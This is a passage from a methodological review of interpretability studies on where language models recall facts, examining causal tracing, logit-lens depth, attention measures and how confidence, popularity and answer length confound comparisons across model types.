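They also trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the tracing effects at three token positions. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance. Ordinary text was the easiest to recognize. Among 250 recalled cases from GPT-2 XL, the network classified 180 correctly and mistook 52 for shortcuts. Its accuracy may be inflated if different wordings of the same fact appeared in both the training and test data. The network could also have learned to recognize the recall set by something other than its scenario, since that set differs from the others in several ways.

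### What information flow adds

The October 2024 preprint relied on causal tracing, so its conclusions were about tracing maps and the effects of averaging them. The version that Saynova and colleagues published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2025 adds an analysis of information flow, using two methods from a 2023 study by Mor Geva and colleagues. One is attention knockout, which blocks the prompt's last token, across nine neighbouring layers, from attending to a chosen group of earlier tokens. The drop in the answer's probability indicates how much the prediction needed information from those tokens.

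| | Drop when the subject is blocked | Drop when other tokens are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 60% | 45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guess | 40% | 50% |
| Shortcut | None | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

(The 20% for shortcuts is uncertain, since the published text attributes it to "non-relation" positions, apparently a slip for non-subject ones.)

Recalled answers depend most on the subject, which agrees with the main finding of the 2023 study. The recalled cases give weaker support to that study's other finding, that information from the rest of the prompt is critical in early layers. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier numbers average over recall and guesswork. The 60% is consistent with this, since it lies halfway between their 80% and 40%, but many other differences between the samples could also explain it.

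A model that infers South Korean citizenship from the name Ha Songmin must use the name, yet blocking attention to the subject only slightly lowered the probability of name-based answers. It raised the probability of answers based on wording cues. The drop for name-based answers may be small because the name's information reaches the last token indirectly, through the words in between, or because the name filter flags answers that really come from the wording. Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need a deeper analysis.

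The other method applies the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last token and counts how often the top token matches the model's prediction. For shortcuts, the late MLPs often produced the prediction, and the rates had to be plotted on a scale up to 0.9, compared with 0.35 for the other scenarios. For guesses, the rates were low but rose when the researchers counted any of the top three or top ten tokens. They concluded that late MLPs raise the answer's probability without making it a leading candidate.

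This changes the conclusion about shortcuts. The tracing maps showed no decisive position for them, but the published version concludes that late MLPs at the last token play a critical role in both shortcuts and guesses. For shortcuts, the evidence comes mainly from the logit lens, which cannot show that the model needs a layer and may happen to favour common answers such as Canada and Japan.

### Scenario, popularity and confidence vary together

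Saynova and colleagues attribute the different maps to different ways of reaching an answer. But every subject in the recall set has more than 1,000 page views, every subject in the guess set has fewer, and the invented subjects in the shortcut set have none. Because these ranges do not overlap, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the scenario from that of popularity. PrISM also discards the cases that could separate them, which are recalled facts about obscure subjects and guesses about famous ones. The audited facts could partly solve this problem, because all of them have real subjects and nearly all have correct answers. Tracing the 193 obscure facts without a detected cue and comparing them with the 478 popular ones would vary popularity while keeping cue status fixed.

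The threshold is a rough guide to what a model has memorized. In the PopQA experiments, popularity was only weakly related to whether GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model close in size to GPT-2 XL, answered correctly. Llama 2 13B has almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and presumably knows more of the obscure facts, but the threshold is the same for both.

The invented subjects show how often the filters miss a cue. Of GPT-2 XL's stable predictions about them, 8,352 entered the shortcut set, while the filters found no cue for another 1,771. The model could not have memorized facts about invented subjects, so roughly one in six of these predictions must rest on a cue that the filters cannot detect. Sometimes the cue is obvious to a person, as when the model assigns "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy. More than half of the missed cases concern capitals, because the name filter works only for people.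 The recall set has extra protection because its subjects must be popular and its predictions correct, but a correct guess about a famous city could still get through.

The filters probably also affect how common the answers are. The recall set excludes any answer the model readily gives for "He was born in", even when the model has memorized the person's birthplace. This should remove many facts whose object is a large city or country. The recall set would then combine frequent subjects with relatively infrequent objects, while the shortcut set has subjects that never occurred in training and, often, very common objects.

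The small number of recalled facts is another concern. The 1,000 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from at most 191 facts, and several wordings of one fact are not independent observations. If their effects were perfectly correlated, a confidence interval that treated all the prompts as independent would be too narrow by a factor of

√(1000 / 191) ≈ 2.3

The Llama results reduce this concern because their recall sets contain around 600 facts and the maps look much the same. They do not address the popularity confound, because PrISM builds the sets for all three models by the same rules.

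Differences in confidence could still confound the comparison between scenarios. The main maps use the prompts with the highest probabilities in each set. For GPT-2 XL, 1,000 prompts are the top 76% of the recall set, the top 30% of the guesses and the top 12% of the shortcuts, so the selection is much stricter in some scenarios than in others and does not make their probabilities equal. When Saynova and colleagues compared raw and normalized averages of the mixture, the peak at the last subject token weakened but remained. This check addresses how much weight each case gets, but it would not detect a change in location that comes with confidence.

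They did find signs of such a change. When they repeated the analysis with the lowest-probability prompts from each set, the last token of the prompt had larger effects, as it does in guesses. (The makeup of this sample is unclear, because the caption gives 330 recalled, 340 shortcut and 330 guessed cases, while the labels on the separate maps give 400, 400 and 200.) Many of the low-probability prompts in the recall set are probably awkward wordings of facts that also appear among the high-probability ones, since the templates for place of death include "expired at" and "succumbed at". The subjects would then be about equally popular in both groups, and popularity could not explain the shift. Saynova and colleagues leave open whether their paraphrase test measures confidence poorly or models work differently when the probability is low.

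## Causal tracing at matched confidence in two kinds of language model

PrISM's test sets differed in confidence as well as in how the model reached its answer. In a study released in June 2026, Park and Jo compared two kinds of language model at equal confidence to test whether they recall facts in the same place. One is the ordinary left-to-right model, and the other is the masked diffusion model, which is trained on text with a random share of the tokens hidden to fill them in using the words on both sides. A masked diffusion model generates text by starting from a row of mask tokens and replacing them over several steps, in any order.

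The main comparison pairs two left-to-right models with diffusion models of similar size and depth, LLaMA-3-8B with LLaDA-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B. All four are instruction-tuned. Qwen and Dream are the closer match because Dream's training started from Qwen's weights, while LLaDA's started from scratch.

Park and Jo started with the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly in 2022. For each model, they kept the facts whose complete answer was the model's most likely next token, which limits the trace to one-token answers. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens after the prompt and read the answer from the first mask in a single pass. They normalized the effects.

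All four models had an early site in the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token and a late site in the upper attention layers at the answer position. The early peak was lower and more spread out in the diffusion models.

### Why a weaker peak might only mean less confident facts

The correct answers in these samples had an average clean probability of 0.71 in LLaMA, 0.54 in LLaDA, 0.49 in Qwen and 0.45 in Dream. LLaMA's peak could therefore be taller than LLaDA's simply because LLaMA assigns the correct answers a higher clean probability.

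Normalizing does not rule this out. A less confident sample probably contains more half-guessed answers, and guesses in PrISM depended on the end of the prompt more than on the subject. Measuring effects in probability also gives larger normalized effects for facts the model is confident about. Suppose that restoring a state always recovers 80% of the lost log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)]. If noise has cut a fact's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, restoration raises it to 0.85, a normalized effect of 0.89. If noise has cut it from 0.20 to 0.01, restoration raises it to 0.12, a normalized effect of 0.56.

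LLaDA is more confident than Qwen on average, yet its peak is far lower, which was already a hint that confidence could not be the whole explanation.

### Thirds of each model's facts

Park and Jo first checked whether the peak's location changes with confidence, since comparing peak heights between models makes little sense if the peaks are in different places. They split each model's facts into thirds by clean probability. The table gives the peak at the early site as a percentage of the lost probability.

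| | Cut points between thirds | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.60, 0.91 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen | 0.35, 0.59 | 72.0 | 68.9 | 77.0 |
| LLaDA | 0.41, 0.70 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| Dream | 0.28, 0.57 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 52.6 |

In every model, the peak was in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token in all three confidence thirds. It was highest in the top third, but the middle third was slightly below the lowest in three models and level with it in Dream. From the lowest third to the highest, the peak grew by 75% in LLaDA and 57% in Dream, the two diffusion models, compared with 18% in LLaMA and 7% in Qwen. Some of this growth may come from the probability scale, as in the log-odds example.

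The thirds are relative to each model, so they can't be compared across models. LLaMA's lowest third includes facts with a probability of almost 0.60, which would be in Dream's highest third.

### Bins of equal confidence

To compare the models, Park and Jo sorted the facts into bins by absolute clean probability. Each cell below gives the peak in percent, with the number of facts in brackets.

| Clean probability | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
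|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71 (36) | 21 (53) | 84 (53) | 34 (109) |
| 0.2–0.3 | 45 (32) | 18 (59) | 65 (124) | 28 (89) |
| 0.3–0.4 | 71 (62) | 16 (52) | 76 (93) | 34 (76) |
| 0.4–0.5 | 78 (73) | 14 (66) | 77 (100) | 35 (66) |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76 (77) | 19 (62) | 66 (89) | 41 (79) |
| 0.6–0.7 | 59 (76) | 23 (71) | 74 (82) | 45 (55) |
| 0.7–0.8 | 68 (76) | 20 (57) | 74 (49) | 46 (52) |
| 0.8–0.9 | 66 (120) | 38 (72) | 85 (50) | 49 (58) |
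| 0.9–1.0 | 86 (283) | 49 (56) | 93 (36) | 67 (37) |

The diffusion model has the lower peak in all nine bins of both pairs. LLaDA reaches between 18% and 57% of LLaMA's peak, and Dream between 41% and 72% of Qwen's. Within each pair, the two models' average probabilities differ by at most 0.016 in every bin except the top one, where they differ by up to 0.034. Some bins are small, and LLaMA's dip to 45 comes from only 32 facts, so single cells are not very reliable. But the direction is hard to attribute to luck, because if the two kinds of model did not differ, a diffusion model would have the lower peak in all nine bins about once in 512 tries.

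The bins also allow a rough estimate of how much of the original gap was due to confidence. Weighting each bin by its number of facts gives an average peak of 74 for LLaMA and 24 for LLaDA. If LLaDA's facts were distributed over the bins as LLaMA's are, its average would rise to 32. Confidence therefore accounts for about 7 of the 50 points between them, or 15%. For Qwen and Dream it accounts for nothing: Dream's average is 39 with either set of weights. (An average of bin peaks is not exactly the peak of the whole sample, but it should be close.)

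The bins leave out facts with a clean probability below 0.1, where the normalized fraction is unstable. Judging from the published medians and bin counts, this removed around 50 facts from Dream, perhaps 15 from LLaDA and almost none from the other two. Few facts fall below 0.1 because every answer had to be the model's top choice. The exclusion doesn't remove facts whose answer stays probable under noise because the prompt gives it away. A fact whose probability drops from 0.90 to 0.88 passes the threshold, but its fraction is as unstable as that of a fact that drops from 0.03 to 0.01.

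### Does a lower peak mean that recall is more distributed?

Park and Jo conclude that the weaker signal is intrinsic and that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Binning by confidence rules out confidence as the main cause of the lower peak, but the claim that recall is more spread out needs further evidence.

They checked the site in LLaDA and Dream with two other methods. One multiplies each MLP's output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which estimates how strongly the answer depends on that output. The other is the MLP knockout that replaces outputs with zeros. Both produced layer rankings similar to those from tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Rank correlation ignores the size of each layer's effect, so this agreement supports the location of the peak but not the finding that it is weak.

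*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports a more concentrated effect in LLaDA. Its experiments mask the subject, then restore all the subject's tokens together over a block of layers. Restoring everything in layers 0 to 8 recovers 94% of the lost probability, which is unsurprising because it nearly gives the model the name again. The results for parts of the block are more informative. Restoring only the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovers 78%, restoring only the attention in layer 0 recovers 24%, and restoring both recovers 94%. No single MLP recovers more than 3%.

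This agrees with Park and Jo that no single layer is enough, but nearly all the effect lies in a fairly compact region, the early layers at the tokens of the subject's name. In a diffusion model, every token of the name can attend to all the others, so there is less reason for the information to collect at the last token than in a left-to-right model. A trace that restores one position at a time will then find a low peak even if recall happens in a small part of the network. Noise could also contribute, because diffusion models are never trained on noisy word vectors. Tracing both members of a pair at equal confidence, with whole subjects restored, would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

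### The facts inside a bin

Two facts with a clean probability of 0.95 are equally easy for the models that produced them, but one may be more famous than the other. Park and Jo filtered the facts separately for each model, and the bins contain 835 facts for LLaMA, 548 for LLaDA, 676 for Qwen and 621 for Dream. These totals mean that LLaMA and LLaDA share at least 174 facts, and Qwen and Dream at least 88. The true overlap is probably much larger, but the causal tracing does not depend on it. Their editing tests were stricter and used the same 200 facts at each answer length for both models in a pair.

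Differences in popularity would probably raise LLaDA's peak relative to LLaMA's, yet LLaDA's peak is lower. LLaDA's top bin holds the most confident 10% of its binned facts, while LLaMA's holds the top 34%. If each model is most confident about the most famous facts, those in LLaDA's top bin should be more famous on average. Shortcuts are a more serious concern. The audit by Saynova and colleagues found a possible cue in 510 of the 1,209 facts. A model that answers fewer of the facts correctly may get a larger share of its correct answers from such cues, and shortcuts gave a flat map in PrISM. Tracing only the facts that both models answer correctly would address much of this problem.

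### Matching on an intermediate cause

Confidence matching addresses a real problem but can create others when a researcher is studying frequency. Training frequency influences the measured effect partly through the model's confidence, so holding confidence constant blocks that part of the influence, which the researcher may want to measure.

An invented example with 100 rare and 100 frequent facts shows what can happen:

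| | Low confidence (peak 0.30) | High confidence (peak 0.60) | Average peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 80 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Frequent facts | 20 | 80 | 0.54 |

Frequency raised the average peak by half, entirely by making the model more confident in its answers. Within each level of confidence, rare and frequent facts have the same peak, so matching on confidence reduces the difference to zero even though frequency affects the peak.

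Matching can also introduce bias. Confidence has several causes, so when a model gives an obscure fact a confidence of 0.9, the reason is often something other than recall, such as a revealing name. Suppose the model is highly confident about 70 of 100 popular facts, 60 through recall and 10 through such cues, and about 15 of 100 obscure facts, 5 through recall and 10 through cues. Cues are equally common in the two full groups, but among the confident facts they account for 14% of the popular ones and 67% of the obscure ones. Comparing popular and obscure facts at equal confidence would then largely compare recall with guessing from names.

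Whether to match on confidence at all depends partly on the purpose of localization. One view is that localization should find strong storage. Thoroughly learned facts leave a clearer trace than barely learned ones, which leave little to locate, so adjusting for this difference discards the signal. This view has some merit, since an anatomist who wants to find an organ starts with specimens in which it is well developed. The other view is that storage strength is a confound, because a taller peak for capitals than for composers may show only that the model knows capitals better.

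Both views are reasonable because they answer different questions. A claim about where recall happens should still hold after matching, since weak and strong facts can be stored in the same place. Frequency, however, probably affects recall mainly by strengthening storage, so a claim about its effect should start with the unmatched difference. Matching then shows how much of that difference remains at equal confidence, though the bias from cues can make even this remainder misleading.

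Park and Jo were asking about the kind of model, and matching on confidence makes sense for that purpose. But if diffusion training stores facts less firmly, lower confidence is one of its effects, and matching removes that part of the difference between the two kinds. They report the gap with and without matching, and it is similar either way.

### Why the site stays put here and moves in PrISM

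In Park and Jo's models, confidence changed the height of the peak but not its location. In PrISM, guesses depended mainly on the late layers at the last token, and that position mattered more for low-probability prompts. The two findings seem incompatible, though they come from very different samples.

Park and Jo kept only correct answers that were the model's top choice. PrISM's guesses did not have to be correct or the top choice, and many of them would have failed this filter. Even the least confident third is not very uncertain, at least in LLaMA, where it extends to 0.60. All the facts had also passed the filter for GPT-2 XL in 2022.

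The tests also measure different things. Restoring the final layer's state at the answer position returns the clean answer by construction, so the late site always has a high value there, and a search for the peak has to exclude that region. The published results for each third therefore give heights only for the early site. As confidence falls, the late site could gain importance while the early site stays where it is, which is roughly the shift Saynova and colleagues saw in their low-probability prompts. Reporting the ratio of the two sites' values for each third would show whether this happens.

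Park and Jo also did not measure frequency or popularity, so they showed stability only across confidence levels. A question about a famous person can fall in the lowest third of confidence if it is awkwardly worded, and one about an obscure person can fall in the highest third if the person's name hints at the answer. Their result makes it less likely that rare facts have a different early site, but does not rule it out.

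Park and Jo traced three more pairs of models, without splitting by confidence, and five of the six models fit the pattern, peaking at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model with 355 million parameters, which peaked at the *first* subject token. GPT-2 medium, the left-to-right model whose weights DiffuGPT-m started from, peaked at the last. Editing DiffuGPT-m still worked best at the last subject token, where 91% of edits succeeded, compared with 62% at the first.

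### Other comparisons without matching

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both written and spoken prompts. They used the known facts from 2022 as both text and synthetic speech. Text produced the familiar pattern, while speech produced a much weaker, more diffuse one. They filtered the facts separately for the two forms of input, defined the effect as a raw difference in probability, and reported no matching on confidence. They suggest that the weaker pattern comes from noise, an imperfect mapping between speech tokens and words, or a gap between the model's representations of speech and text. Lower confidence would also produce a weak peak, and the model seems likely to have been less confident on speech, since an automatic transcriber got 19% of the words in the spoken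 prompts wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model recalls facts from speech by a different mechanism or by the same mechanism with less confidence.

In a larger comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 left-to-right models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs at the last subject token had the strongest effects. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, early attention layers at that token also had strong effects, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions they had stronger effects than the MLPs.

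The main test used 100 CounterFact statements whose object the model had predicted correctly. Choe and colleagues do not say whether all the models received the same 100, and they did not equalize confidence. They also averaged raw effects, so peak heights cannot be compared across models.

Their conclusion depends less on the height of the effects than on the balance between the attention and MLP effects within one model. That balance is more robust because both effects are measured on the same facts, with the same clean and corrupted probabilities. If Qwen were only less confident, both effects would shrink. Confidence could still affect the balance indirectly, since a raw average gives the most weight to the facts a model is most confident about, and these may differ in kind between Qwen and GPT-2 XL.

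Choe and colleagues partly addressed this in a follow-up test. They built a set of 100 sentences with one-token subjects and reworded the prompts until all the models gave the same predictions. Early attention remained stronger in the Qwen models than in the GPT family. The test holds the facts and answers constant but not the confidence, since a model can rank "Paris" first with a probability of 0.2 or 0.9.

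Interventions that remove a module gave mixed results. When the researchers restored a state but put back the corrupted output of the most important attention layer, Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost only 8% of the effect, compared with 84% when they did the same with an MLP layer. They argue that information can get around a blocked attention layer, so they then used a knockout that sets five neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia text about it. Blocking early attention lowered this count substantially in both Qwen and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which does not fit a clean division between families.

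Park and Jo's traces support a weaker version of the finding. They also found that early attention contributed in Qwen and in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights, but the MLP site was still the main one in both. Because their measure was normalized and their sample was several times larger, it seems safer to conclude that Qwen uses early attention as well as MLPs than that it recalls facts in attention instead.

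Even a well-established difference between model families might not come from architecture. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, the tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none explained the pattern. Models derived from Qwen share its training history as well as its design. Each family also has its own training data, so a fact that was common in LLaMA's may have been rarer in Qwen's. Testing every model on the same facts controls for how popular those facts are in the world, but not for how often they appeared in each model's training data.

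## Reading answers layer by layer for popular and obscure entities

Causal tracing finds the states that an answer depends on, while the logit lens can show how deep in the network the answer becomes readable. An early study of this kind, *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024), compared that depth for popular and obscure entities. It tested five Llama-2 models (7B and 13B, each with and without chat training, and 70B) on six PopQA relations: capital, genre, occupation, religion, screenwriter and sport.

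Within each relation, they ranked the questions by popularity, formed five batches of 50 and compared the first, third and fifth. They asked each question in ten wordings, always after 16 solved examples from the same relation. PopQA has almost 900 questions per relation on average, and the paper does not explain how they chose 250, so the "least popular" batch could be the relation's 50 least popular questions or only its 201st to 250th most popular.

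At every layer they decoded the hidden state and measured its KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, from a target that puts all its probability on the first token of the correct answer. Every other token has zero weight in the sum, so the distance at layer l is simply

distance(l) = −log P(correct first token at layer l)

For the most popular batch, this distance fell earlier and faster. The readings approached the answer in the middle of the network, around layers 10 to 15 of 32 in the 7B model and 30 to 40 of 80 in the 70B model, and usually moved somewhat away from it just before the output. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that popular questions undergo less processing, which can only mean that the later layers change less, since the model runs every question through all its layers.

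(Their formula multiplies the state by the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. Llama-2 has a separate matrix for its output, and using the wrong one would distort the curves. This may just be loose notation.)

### How confidence can look like depth

At the last layer, the distance is the model's confidence on a logarithmic scale. Early states contain little information about the answer, so questions about popular and obscure entities should start at similar distances. If the model is more confident about the popular ones at the last layer, their curve has to fall further over the same number of layers, so it will be steeper on average even if the model finds both kinds of answer at the same depth.

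In an invented example, two facts gain the same share of their final probability at each layer, but one ends at 0.9 and the other at 0.3.

| Layer | Share of final probability | Confident fact | Unsure fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 28 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A researcher who counts an answer as found once its probability passes 0.25 will place the confident fact at layer 20 and the unsure one at layer 28, even though both reach half their final probability by layer 24. The logarithmic distance also makes the confident fact seem ahead throughout, because that fact is closer to its target by log 3, or about 1.1, at every layer in the table.

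*Relation Before Entity* (2026) used a threshold of 0.4 to find the layers where information about the relation and the entity begins to control a model's output, then repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. The relation came first in all 16 combinations of model and threshold. This is a good check against an arbitrary cutoff, but it would not detect a confidence effect like the one above. In the table, the fact the model is confident about reaches the threshold first at 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.4 the fact it is unsure about never reaches it.

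Dividing each curve by its own final value would remove the illusion, as would recording the layer after which the correct answer stays the top token, provided the analysis includes only correct answers. That layer is a version of prediction depth, a measure from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), which argued that deep networks settle easy examples within a few layers and use more layers for difficult ones. Belrose and colleagues linked greater prediction depth to slow learning, so a real difference between popular and obscure facts is plausible, but the distance curves can't establish it. Another option is to compare the two groups at equal confidence, as Park and Jo did for two kinds of model, but this carries the same risk of filling the obscure group with answers that can be guessed from a name.

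### Wrong answers in the averages

Bajpai and colleagues do not mention keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly, so their batches appear to include some that it gets wrong. For these questions, the curve tracks the probability of the correct answer, which the model does not give, and the model may not recall the fact at any layer.

Suppose that every known fact reaches a distance of 0.3 by layer 20, in the popular and obscure batches alike, while every unknown fact stays at 8. If the model knows 80% of the popular facts and 20% of the obscure ones, the averages at layer 20 are

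popular: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.84

obscure: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.46

The curve for popular entities is far ahead of the curve for obscure ones, even though the known facts in both batches appeared at the same layer. These numbers are invented, but LLaMA-3-8B showed a similarly wide gap in accuracy in data from Cheang and colleagues.

Dropping the wrong answers would solve this problem but bring back the known-fact filter, which favors facts that are easy to guess. It would also leave few answers to average, since at 10% accuracy only five of 50 obscure questions would remain. Such a study needs much larger batches of questions about obscure entities, and it should plot correct and incorrect answers separately.

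### The frequency and length of the answer

The batches differ in their answers as well as their subjects, because Bajpai and colleagues define a question's popularity as the mean page views of its subject and object. Page views vary so widely that the mean usually depends mostly on the larger number. A subject with 100 views and an answer with 600,000 gets a score of 300,050, while a subject with 50,000 views and an answer with 20,000 gets only 35,000. The top batch is therefore likely to contain famous answers, which may be easier to read with a lens.

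In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first circulated in October 2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues studied the frequency of the tokens that a lens reads in early layers. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and grouped each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in English Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those early guesses.

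The guesses could come from the lens instead of the model. When a state contains little information, a lens trained to imitate the final output does best by predicting common tokens. Gupta and colleagues compared each token's average probability in early layers with its average at the output and found a close match. This is weak evidence that the guesses come from the model, because a lens would also learn to reproduce the average output if the states contained no useful information. They also retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early guess in Pythia. This is more convincing, though it covers only one token.

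The ordinary logit lens showed the opposite, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early states, and show that it greatly understates the probability of frequent tokens there. Bajpai and colleagues also used an untuned lens, so it could have understated the probability of common answers in the earliest layers. Both results mainly concern words like "the" and "of", and it's uncertain how far they apply to the difference between a common city name and a rare one.

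The length of the answer may matter more. Gupta and colleagues also ran the tuned lens on MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, and kept only correct answers. They recorded the average layer at which each answer token first became the lens's top choice. For one-token answers, this was around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. For the first token of a longer answer, it was about layer 25 in both models. Later tokens reached the top at earlier layers. In Pythia, the averages for the three tokens of a three-token answer were roughly layers 27, 20 and 12. The pattern was similar when they recorded the last time a token crossed a given rank instead of the first.

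Tokenizers usually encode frequent strings as single tokens and split rare names into pieces. Famous answers should therefore be single tokens more often than obscure ones. Bajpai and colleagues measured only the first token of each answer, so this difference in tokenization alone could produce a gap of several layers between popular and obscure questions. Popularity could also explain why Gupta and colleagues found that longer answers took more layers than one-token answers, since one-token answers are probably more popular and the study did not control for popularity. When they repeated the analysis on incorrect answers, using Gemini 2.5 to mark where each answer ended, longer answers no longer took more layers.

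In the comparison between token positions for two-token answers in Llama-3-8B, the first-token average covers 1,086 prompts and the second-token average covers 2,378. Many of the second tokens must come from facts missing from the first-token average, so part of the difference could come from the facts rather than the positions.

A better test would hold the answer fixed. Relations such as sport and religion have few possible answers, so a researcher could compare famous and obscure footballers, for whom the correct answer is always "football". The answer's frequency and length would then be the same for both groups and only the subject would vary, although the model would presumably still give "football" a higher probability for the famous players.

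### Attention to the words of the question

Bajpai and colleagues also measured how strongly the model attends to a question's key tokens, which are the subject's name (such as "Ireland") and the words that express the relation (such as "capital"). Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. For each layer, they averaged each key token's weight over all heads, took the highest of these averages, and averaged that over the ten wordings. The resulting weights were highest in the middle layers and lower for popular questions than for obscure ones. They interpret this as the model overlooking essential parts of a question when the subject is famous.

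*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same model family, seems to suggest the opposite. Using over 40,000 prompts in ten datasets, it found that correct answers were associated with more attention to the key tokens. Since models answer questions about popular entities correctly more often, one would expect the key tokens in those questions to get more attention.

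Both results can nevertheless hold in the same data, as another invented example shows:

| | Share correct | Attention when correct | Attention when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular questions | 80% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.112 |
| Obscure questions | 20% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.148 |

Questions about popular entities get less attention on average. When each row has the same number of questions, correct answers still get slightly more attention than wrong ones overall (0.132 against 0.128), and clearly more within each row.

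The two studies also measured different quantities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare correct and incorrect answers using the attention contribution, the vector that a head moves from the name to the end of the prompt. Its size depends on both the attention weight and what the head extracts from the name. A weight of 0.10 on a vector of length 20 produces a larger contribution than a weight of 0.15 on one of length 10. Cheang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent entities produce longer hidden-state vectors, which would fit this explanation. However, Llama models rescale every hidden state before attention uses it, so the extra length would not directly increase the contribution.

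Yuksekgonul and colleagues did use plain attention weights in other tests. A linear regression on the weights from all heads and layers predicted the popularity of basketball players, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on held-out players. They measured popularity by the number of sites linked from a player's Wikidata page, and one of their highest tiers includes the singer R. Kelly. The regression shows that popularity affects the pattern of attention, but the average over heads could still fall as popularity rises, because a regression can give some heads positive coefficients and others negative ones. Averaging also hides specialized heads. In a layer of 32 heads, a rise of 0.3 in one head changes the mean by less than 0.01.

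A second predictor used the same attention weights to estimate whether an answer was correct. It did about as well as the model's confidence and better than popularity alone. So attention is related to correctness in ways that the count of linked sites does not capture, though that count may be a poor measure of training frequency.

Obscure names tend to contain rare tokens, which could explain part of the extra attention to obscure questions. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined how strongly a token attracts attention regardless of context. This strength correlated with the token's frequency at −0.68 in one head and −0.31 in another, so rare tokens attracted more attention. That analysis concerns the first stage of processing, while the weights in Bajpai and colleagues peaked in the middle layers, so the link is only a possibility.

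The two attention findings are compatible, but neither supports the other. Settling the matter would require applying both measures to each attention head on the same set of questions, with correct and incorrect answers separated for both popular and obscure subjects.

### Rewordings and relations

Bajpai and colleagues also recorded the vector from each MLP's first expansion, before the nonlinearity, and compared it across the ten wordings of a question. For popular questions, the vectors in the middle layers were less similar and the model's answers varied more with the wording, although the model gave the correct token a higher probability. They named this combination "information anxiety".

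However, the wordings differ in meaning. Besides "What is the capital of" a place, they include questions about its "primary city" and the urban centre that "holds a central role" there. For a famous country these could be different cities, and a model that has stored information about several of them should respond differently to each question. A model with no information about an obscure district has no basis for distinguishing the questions. Lower similarity could therefore reflect more stored knowledge of the subject.

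Their measure of varying answers has a more basic problem. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one and took the standard deviation over the ten wordings. If the model gives ten different wrong answers with no overlap, all ten scores are zero and so is the measured variation. With simple right-or-wrong scores and a share q of correct answers, the standard deviation is

√(q(1 − q))

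which rises from 0.22 at 5% correct to 0.50 at 50% correct. An increase with popularity is what one would expect from accuracy alone.

Bajpai and colleagues also tested whether Llama-2-70B separates relations less well for popular subjects. They took 50 questions at each popularity level from seven relations, including director, producer and composer, and compared the MLP vectors of questions from different relations. The vectors were more similar for popular questions, and at layer 78 of 80 a one-sided Welch's t-test gave p = 0.097. They call this significant at the 90% level, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and a two-sided test would give about 0.19. The comparisons also aren't independent, since each relation appears in several pairs. The result is weak evidence that the model separates relations less well when the subject is popular.

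### Beyond Llama-2

All five models in the popularity study belong to one family from 2023, and frequency may matter less in newer models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models gave the memorized answer clearly more often for countries with frequent names. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare entities firmly, or that the study's frequency estimates, which come from general word counts, may not match Qwen's training data. Countries are also a weak test of frequency effects, because few of them are obscure.

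They also applied the logit lens to 500 prompts per condition and tracked the log-probability of the false capital minus that of the true one. In every family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Taking this difference avoids part of the confidence problem, since anything that raises both log-probabilities equally cancels out. They did not split the curves by frequency, so it is an open question whether the answers separate later for obscure countries.

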